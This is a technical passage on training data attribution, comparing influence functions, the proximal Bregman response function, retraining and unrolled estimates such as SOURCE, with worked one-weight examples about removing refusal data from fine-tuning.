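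In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether removing a single training example had a detectable effect on models trained on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten times with each example and ten times without it, took the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. When an example has no effect, the p-value averages about 0.5. For a small CNN on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the mean p-value was 0.49 when only the batch order varied and 0.69 when the initial weights varied. On 150 MNIST images with only the batch order varying, it was 0.025, so most of the effects there were distinguishable from training noise.

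Starting from fixed weights, as fine-tuning does, therefore helps but is not always enough. In the same MNIST setting, a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA had a mean p-value of 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

Noise in the retrained models pulls a measured correlation towards zero even if the estimates are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

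(8) measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + κ/R)

Here R is the number of retraining runs averaged for each removal, and κ is the variance of the noise in one run divided by the variance of the true effects across removals. For retraining on random subsets of the data, the median κ was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Formula (8) then gives the highest expected score for a perfect method.

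| Noise ratio κ | 1 run per removal | 5 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The last row is closer to what single removals involve. If the effects of examples are additive, the variance of their total across random halves of a dataset of N examples is about N/4 times the variance of single-example effects. For 1,000 examples, a noise ratio of 0.4 on random halves would become about 100 on single removals. A perfect method would then score 0.10 with one run per removal, about as low as influence functions scored on ImageNet.

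Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated runs and subtract it from the observed variance. With that correction, two runs per subset are enough for a reasonably accurate score on random subsets. The effect of removing a single example is harder to measure, and according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a stable average may take an extremely large number of runs.

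Other results also suggest that low scores for single removals come partly from the test itself. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) compared several attribution methods, and all of their correlations dropped sharply when only one example was removed. One of those methods does not assume convergence, so the leftover gradient can't be the whole explanation. The estimates can also be noisy, as *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores change with the order of the training data.

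*LoRIF* (2026) reports a much more careful test. It used GPT-2, 1,024 training passages and 50 removals, with 50 random seeds for each removal and 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and batches so that much of the noise would cancel. Two influence methods reached average Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. Training lasted only three epochs, so influence estimates can evidently carry some information about single examples without full convergence, at least in a small dataset.

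### Groups in convex models

Developers would usually remove safety data as a set, which makes the effect easier to detect but can make the linear extrapolation less accurate. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this extrapolation on logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss is strongly convex, so random starting points and early stopping do not complicate the comparison with retraining.

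"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" (Koh et al., 2019) compared influence estimates with retraining on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and MNIST. For most datasets, it used about 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, while others contained similar examples or examples with high influence on the same test point, which should act together and make the approximation less accurate. The Spearman correlations between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining without each group were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were often far too small. The main exceptions to this underestimation were groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

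The pattern also held for naturally occurring groups. In MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, each crowdworker's examples formed a group, and the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86. The most prolific worker contributed 35,000 examples with a negative estimated effect on test performance. Removing them all and retraining changed performance in the predicted direction.

### Why the estimates were too small

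The influence formula divides the group's gradient by the curvature of the whole training loss. Part of that curvature comes from the group itself and disappears when the group does. Let H_S be the group's share of the Hessian, (1/N) Σ ∇²L(z, θ) over the examples in S. At a minimum, the gradient of the remaining data is −g_S and their curvature is H − H_S, so the two estimates of the change in weights are

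(9) influence formula: H⁻¹ g_S

(10) Newton step on the remaining data: (H − H_S)⁻¹ g_S

In a model with a single weight, if the removed group supplies a fraction v of the curvature, the Newton step is 1/(1 − v) times the influence estimate. This is Cook's factor again, and it accounts for the whole shortfall in the toy example trained to the minimum, where the 9 supplies a fifth of the curvature.

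Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step closely matched the true effects in most of their tests, so the missing curvature explains most of the underestimation. The error grows with the share of the curvature that the removed group supplies. If the group supplies 5% of the curvature in some direction, the influence estimate is about 5% too small there, but if it supplies 90%, the estimate is too small by a factor of ten. Refusal data could cause errors this large, even if it is a small share of the dataset, if few other examples constrain how the model responds to harmful prompts.

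This correction also assumes convergence. If the toy model stops at θ = 2.5, dividing the formula's −1.3 by 0.8 gives −1.6, which is further from the rerun's −0.5. Accounting for the lost curvature can therefore worsen the prediction of a rerun when training stops early.

### Why the pattern is not guaranteed

With many weights, the group supplies different shares of the curvature in different directions, so restoring the missing factor changes the direction of the predicted change as well as increasing its size. Suppose there are two weights, H is the identity matrix, g_S is (0.1, 0.1), and the group supplies 90% of the curvature along the first weight and 10% along the second. The influence formula predicts a change of (0.1, 0.1), but the Newton step is (1.0, 0.11). For a behaviour f = −θ₁ + 2θ₂, the formula predicts an increase of 0.1, while the Newton step gives a decrease of about 0.78.

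Koh and colleagues built similar counterexamples from synthetic data. In one, they chose pairs of training points and a test point for which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. In another, each group consisted of copies of a single point. The formula always underestimated the effect, but by factors that varied so much that it ranked the groups wrongly. Their theory gives bounds for some special cases, and stronger regularisation tightens them. With the weak regularisation in their experiments, the bounds allow much lower correlations than those observed, and Koh and colleagues do not explain the gap.

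Single-example estimates can also miss a group's effect when the examples are redundant. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) consider a model that gets a test point right only if more than half of a set of related examples are in the training data. When most of them are present, removing one rarely matters, but removing many can flip the answer. They prove that the group effect can be exponentially larger than the sum of the single effects. In a smoother version of the example, the single effects add up exactly to the group effect when measured by the log-odds of the correct answer instead of its probability. Refusal datasets may well contain many near-duplicates, so the choice of measure could matter a lot for them.

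Evidence from neural networks is less encouraging than the convex results. In preliminary group tests, Basu and colleagues found good correlations on Iris for small groups but poor ones for large groups. For ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Later GPT-2 experiments in *LoRIF*, which used 232,585 training passages, had more success with ranked groups. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of passages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 2.9 across ten test passages, while removing the lowest-scoring 1% reduced it by 0.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference in direction must come from which passages were removed.

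### A bad approximation or a different question

Koh and colleagues could trace the error to the missing curvature because using a convex model rules out most other explanations. The tests on neural networks couldn't rule them out, so a correlation of 0.2 for a ResNet-50 could reflect a crude inverse Hessian, noise between runs or extra training during the warm start. It could also arise because the formula estimates a local change, whereas retraining measures something else. A better inverse Hessian can't fix that mismatch. In the toy example stopped halfway through training, the formula's prediction differs from the result of retraining even though the curvature is exact and there is no noise.

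Nguyen and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch. In their MNIST experiment, the average influence estimates did not correlate with the average effects of removal, but they did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which is a local change. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. To do so, they need to measure the effect of a local change accurately without the influence formula, in addition to computing the influence estimate and retraining the model. Bae and colleagues made that measurement in 2022, when they split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five components.

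## The question influence functions answer when training stops early

The standard derivation of the influence formula assumes that the final weights minimise the training loss, which they don't if training stops early. Bae and colleagues kept the formula and found a different objective that the final weights do minimise. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the weights that minimise this objective when some examples count for less. The damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate is the exact first derivative of the PBRF, whether or not training converged.

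### The objective, term by term

The objective needs a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from their current values. Let θ(0) be the weights where training stopped, yᵢ(θ) the network's outputs on example i, yᵢ⁰ those outputs at θ(0), and Lᵢ(y) the loss on example i as a function of the outputs. The Bregman divergence is

(11) Dᵢ(y) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yᵢ⁰) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢ⁰)ᵀ(y − yᵢ⁰)

This divergence is the height of the loss at y above its tangent at the current outputs. A convex function never drops below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed.

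Subtracting the tangent also removes the pull towards the training label. For squared error, ½(y − t)² with target t, the divergence is ½(y − yᵢ⁰)², which does not depend on t. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current predictions and its new ones, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This does not depend on the correct token either. Bae and colleagues point out that this amounts to training on the model's current predictions instead of the labels.

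For a removed group S, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(12) (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ)) + ε Σ L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖²

where the sum after ε covers only the examples z in S. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, use this group version. The original paper has a single example and the opposite sign for ε.

- The **prediction penalty**, (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ, discourages changes in the model's predictions on the training set, including its predictions on the removed examples.
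- The **removal term**, ε Σ L(z, θ), rewards a higher loss on S when ε is negative. Full removal corresponds to ε = −1/N.
- The **weight penalty**, (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖², discourages movement of the weights, and λ is the damping constant from the influence formula.

No term in (12) rewards a better fit to the remaining data. Optimizing it therefore does not continue a half-trained model's training, and the model changes only in response to the removal.

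### Why the influence function is the exact derivative

With ε = 0, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θ(0), so θ(0) is a global minimum whether or not training has converged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same argument. The leftover gradient doesn't appear because (11) subtracts it one example at a time.

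The curvature at θ(0) also simplifies. Differentiating Dᵢ twice with respect to the weights gives

Jᵀ H_L J + Σⱼ (∂Lᵢ/∂yⱼ − ∂Lᵢ/∂yⱼ⁰) ∇²yⱼ

where ∂Lᵢ/∂yⱼ⁰ is the value of the derivative at the current outputs. Martens's split of the ordinary Hessian has the same form, but without the subtraction. At θ(0) the two derivatives are equal, so the part that comes from the bending of the network vanishes. What remains, averaged over the examples, is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the weight penalty adds λI. In the standard derivation G + λI is a substitute for the Hessian, whereas in this one it is the true curvature.

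The steps that led from (1) to (4) now give

(13) dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ(0)), summed over the examples z in S

as Grosse and colleagues write it for a single training sequence. Multiplying by −1/N turns this into the usual estimate for removing S, which is (G + λI)⁻¹g_S. The result has become standard in work on language models. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, for example, cite it to justify computing influence on networks that are neither optimal nor stationary.

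Influence functions give the exact derivative of the PBRF only at ε = 0. Full removal means setting ε to −1/N, and the influence estimate extrapolates linearly to that point even though the PBRF is nonlinear. On a large model, methods such as EK-FAC add further error because they approximate G.

### A one-weight example

A model with a single weight θ makes the differences concrete. General data make up 0.9 of the training set and have loss ½θ², so they pull θ towards 0. Refusal data make up the other 0.1 and have loss ½(θ − 10)², so they pull it towards 10. The gradient of the full training loss is

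0.9θ + 0.1(θ − 10) = θ − 1

The minimum is therefore at θ = 1, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. Training follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from θ = −4, so θ = 1 − 5e⁻ᵗ at time t. It stops at t = 0.5, when θ = −2.03.

At that point the leftover gradient is −3.03. The refusal data contribute 0.1 × (−2.03 − 10) = −1.20 of it, and the general data contribute the other −1.83. Both kinds of data are still pulling θ upwards.

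Removal drops the refusal term and leaves the general data at their weight of 0.9. In practice, this matches rerunning training for the same number of epochs, which takes 10% fewer steps because the dataset is 10% smaller.

| Model after removing the refusal data | Calculation | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun, stopped at t = 0.5 | −4e^(−0.45) + 2.03 | −0.52 |
| Warm start, run to convergence | 0 + 2.03 | +2.03 |
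| PBRF without damping | −1.20 / 0.9 | −1.34 |
| Influence function | −1.20 / 1 | −1.20 |

The warm start gives a change of the opposite sign because it finishes the training. The general data alone pull θ from −2.03 up to 0, which is closer to the refusal target of 10. Anyone who read this change as the effect of removing the refusal data would conclude that those data had made the model refuse less.

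The split that Koh and Liang derived shows why the influence function and the warm start give opposite signs. In a Newton step on the remaining data, the leftover gradient of −3.03 contributes +3.03 and the refusal data contributes −1.20. Dividing the sum of these contributions by the remaining curvature of 0.9 gives +2.03, which matches the warm start exactly. The influence function omits the leftover gradient and keeps the refusal term, so its estimate is negative.

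The PBRF also omits the leftover gradient. Its prediction penalty is ½(θ + 2.03)², and the PBRF's minimum is at θ = −3.37. This differs from the influence function's estimate only because removing the refusal data also removes a tenth of the curvature. The same shortfall appeared for groups in convex models.

The influence function gives the right direction for the change in the rerun but overstates its size by a factor of 2.3. In the original run, the refusal data pulled on the weight for only half a unit of time, so removing them takes away only that much pull. The formula instead calculates the effect of an opposite push that continues until the curvature balances it. At full convergence, the influence function no longer overstates the change. It gives −0.9, while the true change and the PBRF are both −1.0.

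Damping can partly make up for short training. A λ of 1.3 would shrink the influence estimate to −0.52, the same as the rerun. Bae and colleagues note that for quadratic losses early stopping has an effect similar to a penalty on the weights, so the match isn't pure coincidence. But it would be hard to choose a λ of 1.3 without already knowing the rerun's result. Most of their experiments used a λ of 0.001, which would leave the estimate here at −1.20.

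### Five parts of the mismatch

Bae and colleagues investigated why influence estimates disagree with retraining. They moved from one to the other by changing one thing at a time and measured how far the model's outputs shifted at each step.

- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and retraining from the finished ones. It can be large when the loss has many minima.
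- The **proximity gap** comes from adding the weight penalty to the warm start, since damping has that effect in the formula.
- The **non-convergence gap** comes from replacing the training loss with the prediction penalty, which stops the model from simply continuing its training. The result is the PBRF.
- The **linearisation error** comes from replacing the PBRF with its straight-line approximation.
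- The **solver error** comes from computing the inverse curvature approximately. They used LiSSA, a method that builds up the answer from many matrix-vector products on random batches.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* uses the word "error" only for linearisation and the solver. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps are differences between well-defined models, so a more accurate algorithm would not close them.

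In the one-weight example, without damping and with an exact solver, the warm-start gap is 2.55, the non-convergence gap is 3.37 and the linearisation error is 0.13. These add up to 6.05, yet the rerun and the influence estimate are only 0.69 apart. The converged warm start lies above both, so the warm-start and non-convergence gaps mostly cancel. The sum is therefore only an upper bound on the mismatch, and a large non-convergence gap does not by itself mean that the influence function predicts a rerun badly.

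### Correlations on real networks

For each network, Bae and colleagues trained a base model on all the data, picked 20 training examples at random, and removed them one at a time. For each removal, they retrained from scratch, ran a warm start, and minimised the PBRF objective from the finished weights. They compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence estimates. The table gives the Pearson and Spearman correlations for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

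| Network | Pearson, retrained from scratch | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, retrained from scratch | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
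| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions clearly agree with the PBRF. The Pearson correlation of −0.55 with retraining for the MLP probably isn't evidence that influence functions predict the opposite of what retraining does. The matching Spearman correlation is 0.01, which suggests that one or two unusual removals produced the negative value. An appendix gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment, with nearly all the other figures unchanged. With 20 removals, unrelated quantities would have correlations of around ±0.23 by chance, so about the most we can conclude from the figures for retraining from scratch is that they show no detectable relationship.

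The contrast between the columns is also not entirely fair to retraining. Each removal had only one retraining run, so noise between runs may have hidden the effects. The PBRF starts from the finished weights and stays close to them, which leaves much less room for noise. Some of the jump from roughly 0 to 0.98 may therefore come from this lower noise.

The retraining from scratch also differed from the original recipe because it lasted 50% longer than the base run, which gave it the same total training as the warm start. In the one-weight example, training from −4 to t = 0.75 without the refusal data ends at −2.04. This differs from the original model by only −0.004, because the extra training almost exactly cancels the effect of the removal. A shift shared by all 20 removals would not change a correlation, but it would distort any comparison of sizes.

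Koh and Liang had earlier reported a much better result for a network that had not converged. Their small CNN was still improving after 500,000 training steps, since doubling the number of steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Influence estimates with a damping of 0.01 had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the results of warm-start retraining. However, they tested the 100 most influential examples, and random examples have smaller effects that are harder to distinguish from noise.

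### Subtracting the extra training

A warm start mixes the effect of removing data with the effect of more training, and a second warm start on the full dataset can separate them. Bae and colleagues tried this on four datasets, using the ordinary Hessian in the influence estimates. The table shows the Pearson correlations between those estimates and the measured changes in test loss. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets.

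| Dataset | Warm start | Warm start minus extra training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This improvement is the paper's best evidence that unfinished training accounts for much of the disagreement between influence functions and warm starts. Both warm starts use the real training loss, so the improvement can't come from choosing an objective to match the formula.

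In the one-weight example, the subtraction gives +2.03 − 3.03 = −1.0, the true effect at convergence. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* derives an influence formula for this difference without assuming stationarity. The formula adds to each example's gradient the example's own curvature multiplied by the distance the weights would move with further training on the full dataset. In the one-weight example, this changes the estimate from −1.20 to 0.1 × (−12.03 + 3.03) = −0.90, the same value the ordinary formula gives at convergence. This value still predicts the rerun poorly, because the rerun also stops early.

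The same paper tests the ordinary formulas against this adjusted form of further training, on tabular, image and text data. At their best, plain gradient dot products matched it more closely than influence functions did at any point, but their accuracy faded as the further training went on, while influence functions were steadier. Using the inverse curvature therefore does not guarantee a better estimate, even when the effect of the extra training is subtracted.

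### Sizes of the five parts

The breakdown itself measures the average distance between the models' outputs on the training data.

| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
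| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In each neural network's row, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors. The whole mismatch disappears for logistic regression, which is strongly convex and trained to convergence. Values are not comparable across rows because the networks produce different kinds of output.

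The transformer is the closest of these networks to a chat model, though it is tiny. Bae and colleagues trained it for only ten epochs because it soon began to overfit. Non-convergence was the largest part of its discrepancy, at 61.7, but the difference from the warm-start gap, 57.9, was within the reported uncertainty. It was the only network in the table with a noticeable linearisation error when a single example was removed, about a sixth of its proximity gap. The claim that the formula tracks the PBRF closely is therefore weakest for the most relevant architecture, and the paper's correlation tests did not include a transformer.

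In further experiments on an MLP, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall mismatch. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so influence functions agreed more closely with the PBRF, while the PBRF moved further from ordinary retraining. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Depth made no clear difference, contrary to the trend Basu and colleagues reported.

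### Removing more data

As Bae and colleagues removed larger groups of examples from the MLP's training set, linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. This matters for refusal data because hardly anyone would remove just one refusal.

In the one-weight example, this error is the 10% shortfall from the lost curvature. A Newton step that leaves out the removed data's curvature would correct it, and applying that step to the PBRF objective gives exactly −1.34. For convex losses, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes such steps as much more accurate than influence functions, but they require a new matrix inversion for each group of removed examples. The paper therefore proposes an estimate that needs less computation, which corrects for each example's own curvature and adds up the results.

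In neural networks, the PBRF is also nonlinear because the network's outputs are not linear in its weights. Choi and colleagues measured the combined error by minimising (12) directly for 100 random groups per model. They removed 30% of the data from a logistic regression, 10% from an MLP and 1% from a ResNet-9. The standard estimate ranked the groups accurately but predicted the sizes of their effects less reliably. Rescaling it to account for the lost curvature improved the fit on all three models. After rescaling, the median R² (where 1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.89 for the logistic regression, 0.99 for the MLP and 0.97 for the ResNet.

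They also found that effects within a group can cancel, so they don't show up in the group's total. When they split each 10% group from the MLP into two clusters with different gradients, the clusters tended to affect different digit classes, sometimes in opposite directions. On all three models, the error was larger for groups whose members' influence scores varied more. A refusal set that mixed clear refusals of dangerous requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones could easily behave this way.

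But random groups are an easy case. Refusals resemble one another, so they may contribute far more than their share of the curvature in a few directions.

### What the PBRF means for refusal data

At full removal, the objective simplifies in a way that shows what kind of model the PBRF describes. Each removed example appears twice, in the prediction penalty and, with the opposite sign, in the removal term. The two copies of its loss cancel, and apart from a constant only a linear push is left:

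−(1/N) ∇Lᵢ(yᵢ⁰)ᵀ(yᵢ(θ) − yᵢ⁰)

The PBRF starts from the finished model and pushes its outputs on the refusal examples away from the written refusals, while keeping its predictions on the remaining data as close as possible to their current values. It therefore describes a constrained local unlearning of the refusal data, not a model that never saw them.

A model that never saw the refusal examples could also differ on the remaining data. Suppose the refusal examples also made the assistant more cautious about ordinary medical questions, and the fine-tuning set contains many such questions. A model retrained without the refusal examples might lose that caution. The prediction penalty would preserve it, because it penalizes changes to the model's current answers to those questions, even if the refusal examples shaped those answers.

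The strength of the push depends on how well the model has learned each refusal. With cross-entropy, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the model. A refusal token at p = 0.5 therefore gets fifty times the push of one at p = 0.99. Refusals that the model has learned thoroughly contribute only a small push in the PBRF, and with damping the weights may hardly move.

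The preference pair from the earlier table is an extreme case. At θ = 10 the gradient is 0.000045, and with a damping of 0.01 the PBRF moves the weight by −0.0045. If training started at θ = 0 and only this pair moved the weight, a rerun without it would leave θ at 0, a change of −10. The local change is more than 2,000 times smaller. In the one-weight example the local change was too large, so no fixed correction factor will convert the local change into the change from a rerun.

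### When the local question is the useful one

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often what people want to know. Much of the change after retraining a half-trained network comes from the additional training, an effect they regard as a nuisance. To that extent, they say, influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining.

This argument is convincing against the warm start, because nobody who asks about refusal data wants the answer +2.03. But a rerun with the original recipe stops as early as the original run did, so it includes no additional training. In the one-weight example, its result of −0.52 comes entirely from the removal. All the comparisons in the paper, even the retraining from scratch, included additional training, so the argument shows that the PBRF is better than those comparisons, but not that it is better than an ordinary rerun.

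They also argue that common uses of influence functions don't depend on predicting a retrained model. To test this, they gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of each example on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and the PBRF and the influence function performed about equally well. A safety team could look for bad refusal examples in the same way. Dixon and colleagues likewise use influence scores to weight the examples from which they build a steering method, which shifts a model's internal activations towards a concept. This doesn't require a counterfactual training run.

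*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* considers outsiders who have the training data and the released weights but not the training algorithm. They cannot rerun training, so the paper proposes measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each example instead.

Retraining also has weaknesses as a standard. *Under the Influence* lists noise between runs and missed group effects, but both matter less when someone removes the whole refusal set and averages a few runs.

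The PBRF is the wrong target for predicting whether a model would still refuse if the developer had left out the refusal data, unless separate evidence shows that it resembles the result of rerunning training without that data. A correlation of 0.98 between influence estimates and the PBRF shows only that linearisation and the solver added little error. It could be just as high for a behaviour where the PBRF and the rerun disagree completely.

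Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF but acknowledge that they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. They expect it to miss strongly nonlinear ones, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a model learns to recognise harmful requests early in fine-tuning and later examples only refine that ability, a small change to the finished weights may reveal very little about whether the ability would have formed without the refusals. Estimating that requires following the training run, which unrolling attempts to do.

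## Estimates that follow the training run

The influence formula uses only the final weights, the training data and the curvature. It does not account for how long training lasted or whether the refusal examples came early or late, although both affect the result of retraining. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines which of the formula's assumptions make its predictions differ from the results of retraining.

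The classical formula depends less on convexity than its usual derivation suggests. If the Hessian at the final weights is invertible, then for any small change in an example's weight in the loss, there is a nearby point where the gradient of the changed loss equals the gradient at which training stopped. The formula gives the rate at which that point moves. The point is stationary if training ended at a stationary point, and otherwise it has the same leftover gradient as the final weights. In the one-weight example, dropping the refusal data while holding the leftover gradient at −3.03 gives θ = −3.37, which is also where the undamped PBRF ends.

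The trouble is that a rerun need not go there, because a small early difference can lead it somewhere else.

### How quickly two runs drift apart

Let τ be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. It serves as a measure of training time, and equals 0.5 at the end of the one-weight example. Suppose two runs use the same batches, but one of them gives some examples an extra weight ε. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between their weights is at most

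(14) C ε τ (1 + e^(2Aτ))

where C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary as the weights move.

A bound like this could be far too pessimistic, so they tested it. They took partly trained checkpoints of BERT (learning to classify film reviews) and a ResNet (learning CIFAR-10), gave 16 training examples extra weight, and continued training with the same batches and random numbers. The distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially with τ in both networks, fast at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the growth rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130, depending on ε. This dependence is a bad sign for linear estimates, because if the response were proportional to ε, a larger ε would scale up the distance without changing its growth rate.

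They then measured how long influence scores stay accurate. They computed scores at one checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples, then continued training 32 times, each time with one training example slightly downweighted. For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

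Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their experiment, which computed all the scores from the starting checkpoint. The experiment shows that such scores go out of date as the weights change, but not whether a derivative taken along the whole run would lose accuracy in the same way.

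A few fine-tuning steps can be enough to correct a wrong prediction. Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps with extra weight on them. This worked much better than relabelling random examples with the same label on film reviews, but it raised the success rate by only 2% on CIFAR-10. A developer could try something similar to correct a mistaken refusal, but the procedure edits a finished model and does not predict the result of rerunning training.

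### Differentiating through each step

Unrolling applies the chain rule to the training steps themselves. Let u_k be the first-order effect, at step k, of removing the group S from the run. It starts at zero, because the rerun begins from the same checkpoint. With plain gradient descent, each step updates it to

(15) u_(k+1) = (I − η_k H_k) u_k + η_k g_(S,k)

where η_k is the learning rate, H_k is the Hessian of the batch loss, and g_(S,k) is the removed examples' share of the batch gradient (zero if the batch contains none of them).

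The right-hand term is the contribution the removed data would have made to the update at this step. The other term carries forward the effects of the contributions missing from earlier steps. These effects shrink where the curvature is positive and the steps are small, because further training brings the two runs closer together. They persist in flat directions and grow in directions of negative curvature. This growth is one way for two runs to diverge exponentially.

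Equation (15) does not require the leftover gradient to be zero. Unrolling instead assumes that every training step is differentiable and that a linear approximation stays accurate up to full removal of the data.

In the one-weight example, the refusal data's gradient is −1.40 at the start and −1.20 at the end. Unrolling adds up the gradient's effects over half a unit of time, shrinking each one according to how much training follows it. An effect at the start shrinks to 61% of its original size. The total is −0.506, compared with −0.518 for the rerun. The 2% difference comes from the straight-line extrapolation.

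Leaving out the shrinkage gives −0.647. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products at saved checkpoints, also leaves it out. Schioppa and colleagues point out that reordering the training steps wouldn't change TracIn's sum, which can't be right when each step depends on the ones before it.

There are two ways to compute the unrolled derivative. Working backwards from the end of training gives the effect of every training example on one behaviour but requires the weights from every step. Working forwards, as in (15), gives the effect of one chosen removal on every behaviour and needs only one extra vector the size of the model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* uses the forward version.

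There is little reason to use forward unrolling to estimate the effect of removing the whole refusal set. Each step needs a gradient and a product with the Hessian, so it takes more computation than retraining without the set, and it gives only a linear approximation. Unrolling is useful for comparing many possible removals, such as when a developer wants to know which of 50,000 examples contribute most to refusals.

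### SOURCE and the meaning of damping

Until recently, exact unrolling was practical only for tiny networks. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, knew of no case with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one. For segment ℓ, let τ_ℓ be the average learning rate times the number of steps, H̄_ℓ the average curvature, and ḡ_ℓ the removed examples' average share of the training gradient. The estimated change in the final weights is

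(16) Δθ ≈ Σ_ℓ P_L ⋯ P_(ℓ+1) (I − P_ℓ) H̄_ℓ⁻¹ ḡ_ℓ, where P_ℓ = exp(−τ_ℓ H̄_ℓ)

and L is the number of segments. The part with ḡ_ℓ is the effect that builds up during segment ℓ. The matrices P in front of it describe how much of that effect survives the later segments.

With a single segment, SOURCE multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature σ by

(17) F(σ) = (1 − e^(−τσ)) / σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, the factor in the undamped influence formula. In flat directions it is close to τ, because the training time limits how far a push can move the weights. A damped influence function has a similar cap, since 1/(σ + λ) can't exceed 1/λ. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, an earlier version of the same paper, therefore suggests setting λ = 1/τ, so that damping accounts for limited training time instead of being just a numerical convenience.

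In the one-weight example, where the curvature is 1, the two factors are equal at λ = 1.54.

| Estimate for removing the refusal data | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Rerun | −0.518 |
| Unrolling | −0.506 |
| SOURCE with one segment | −0.509 |
| Influence function, damping 1.54 | −0.473 |
| Influence function, damping 2 (the 1/τ rule) | −0.401 |
| Influence function, no damping | −1.203 |

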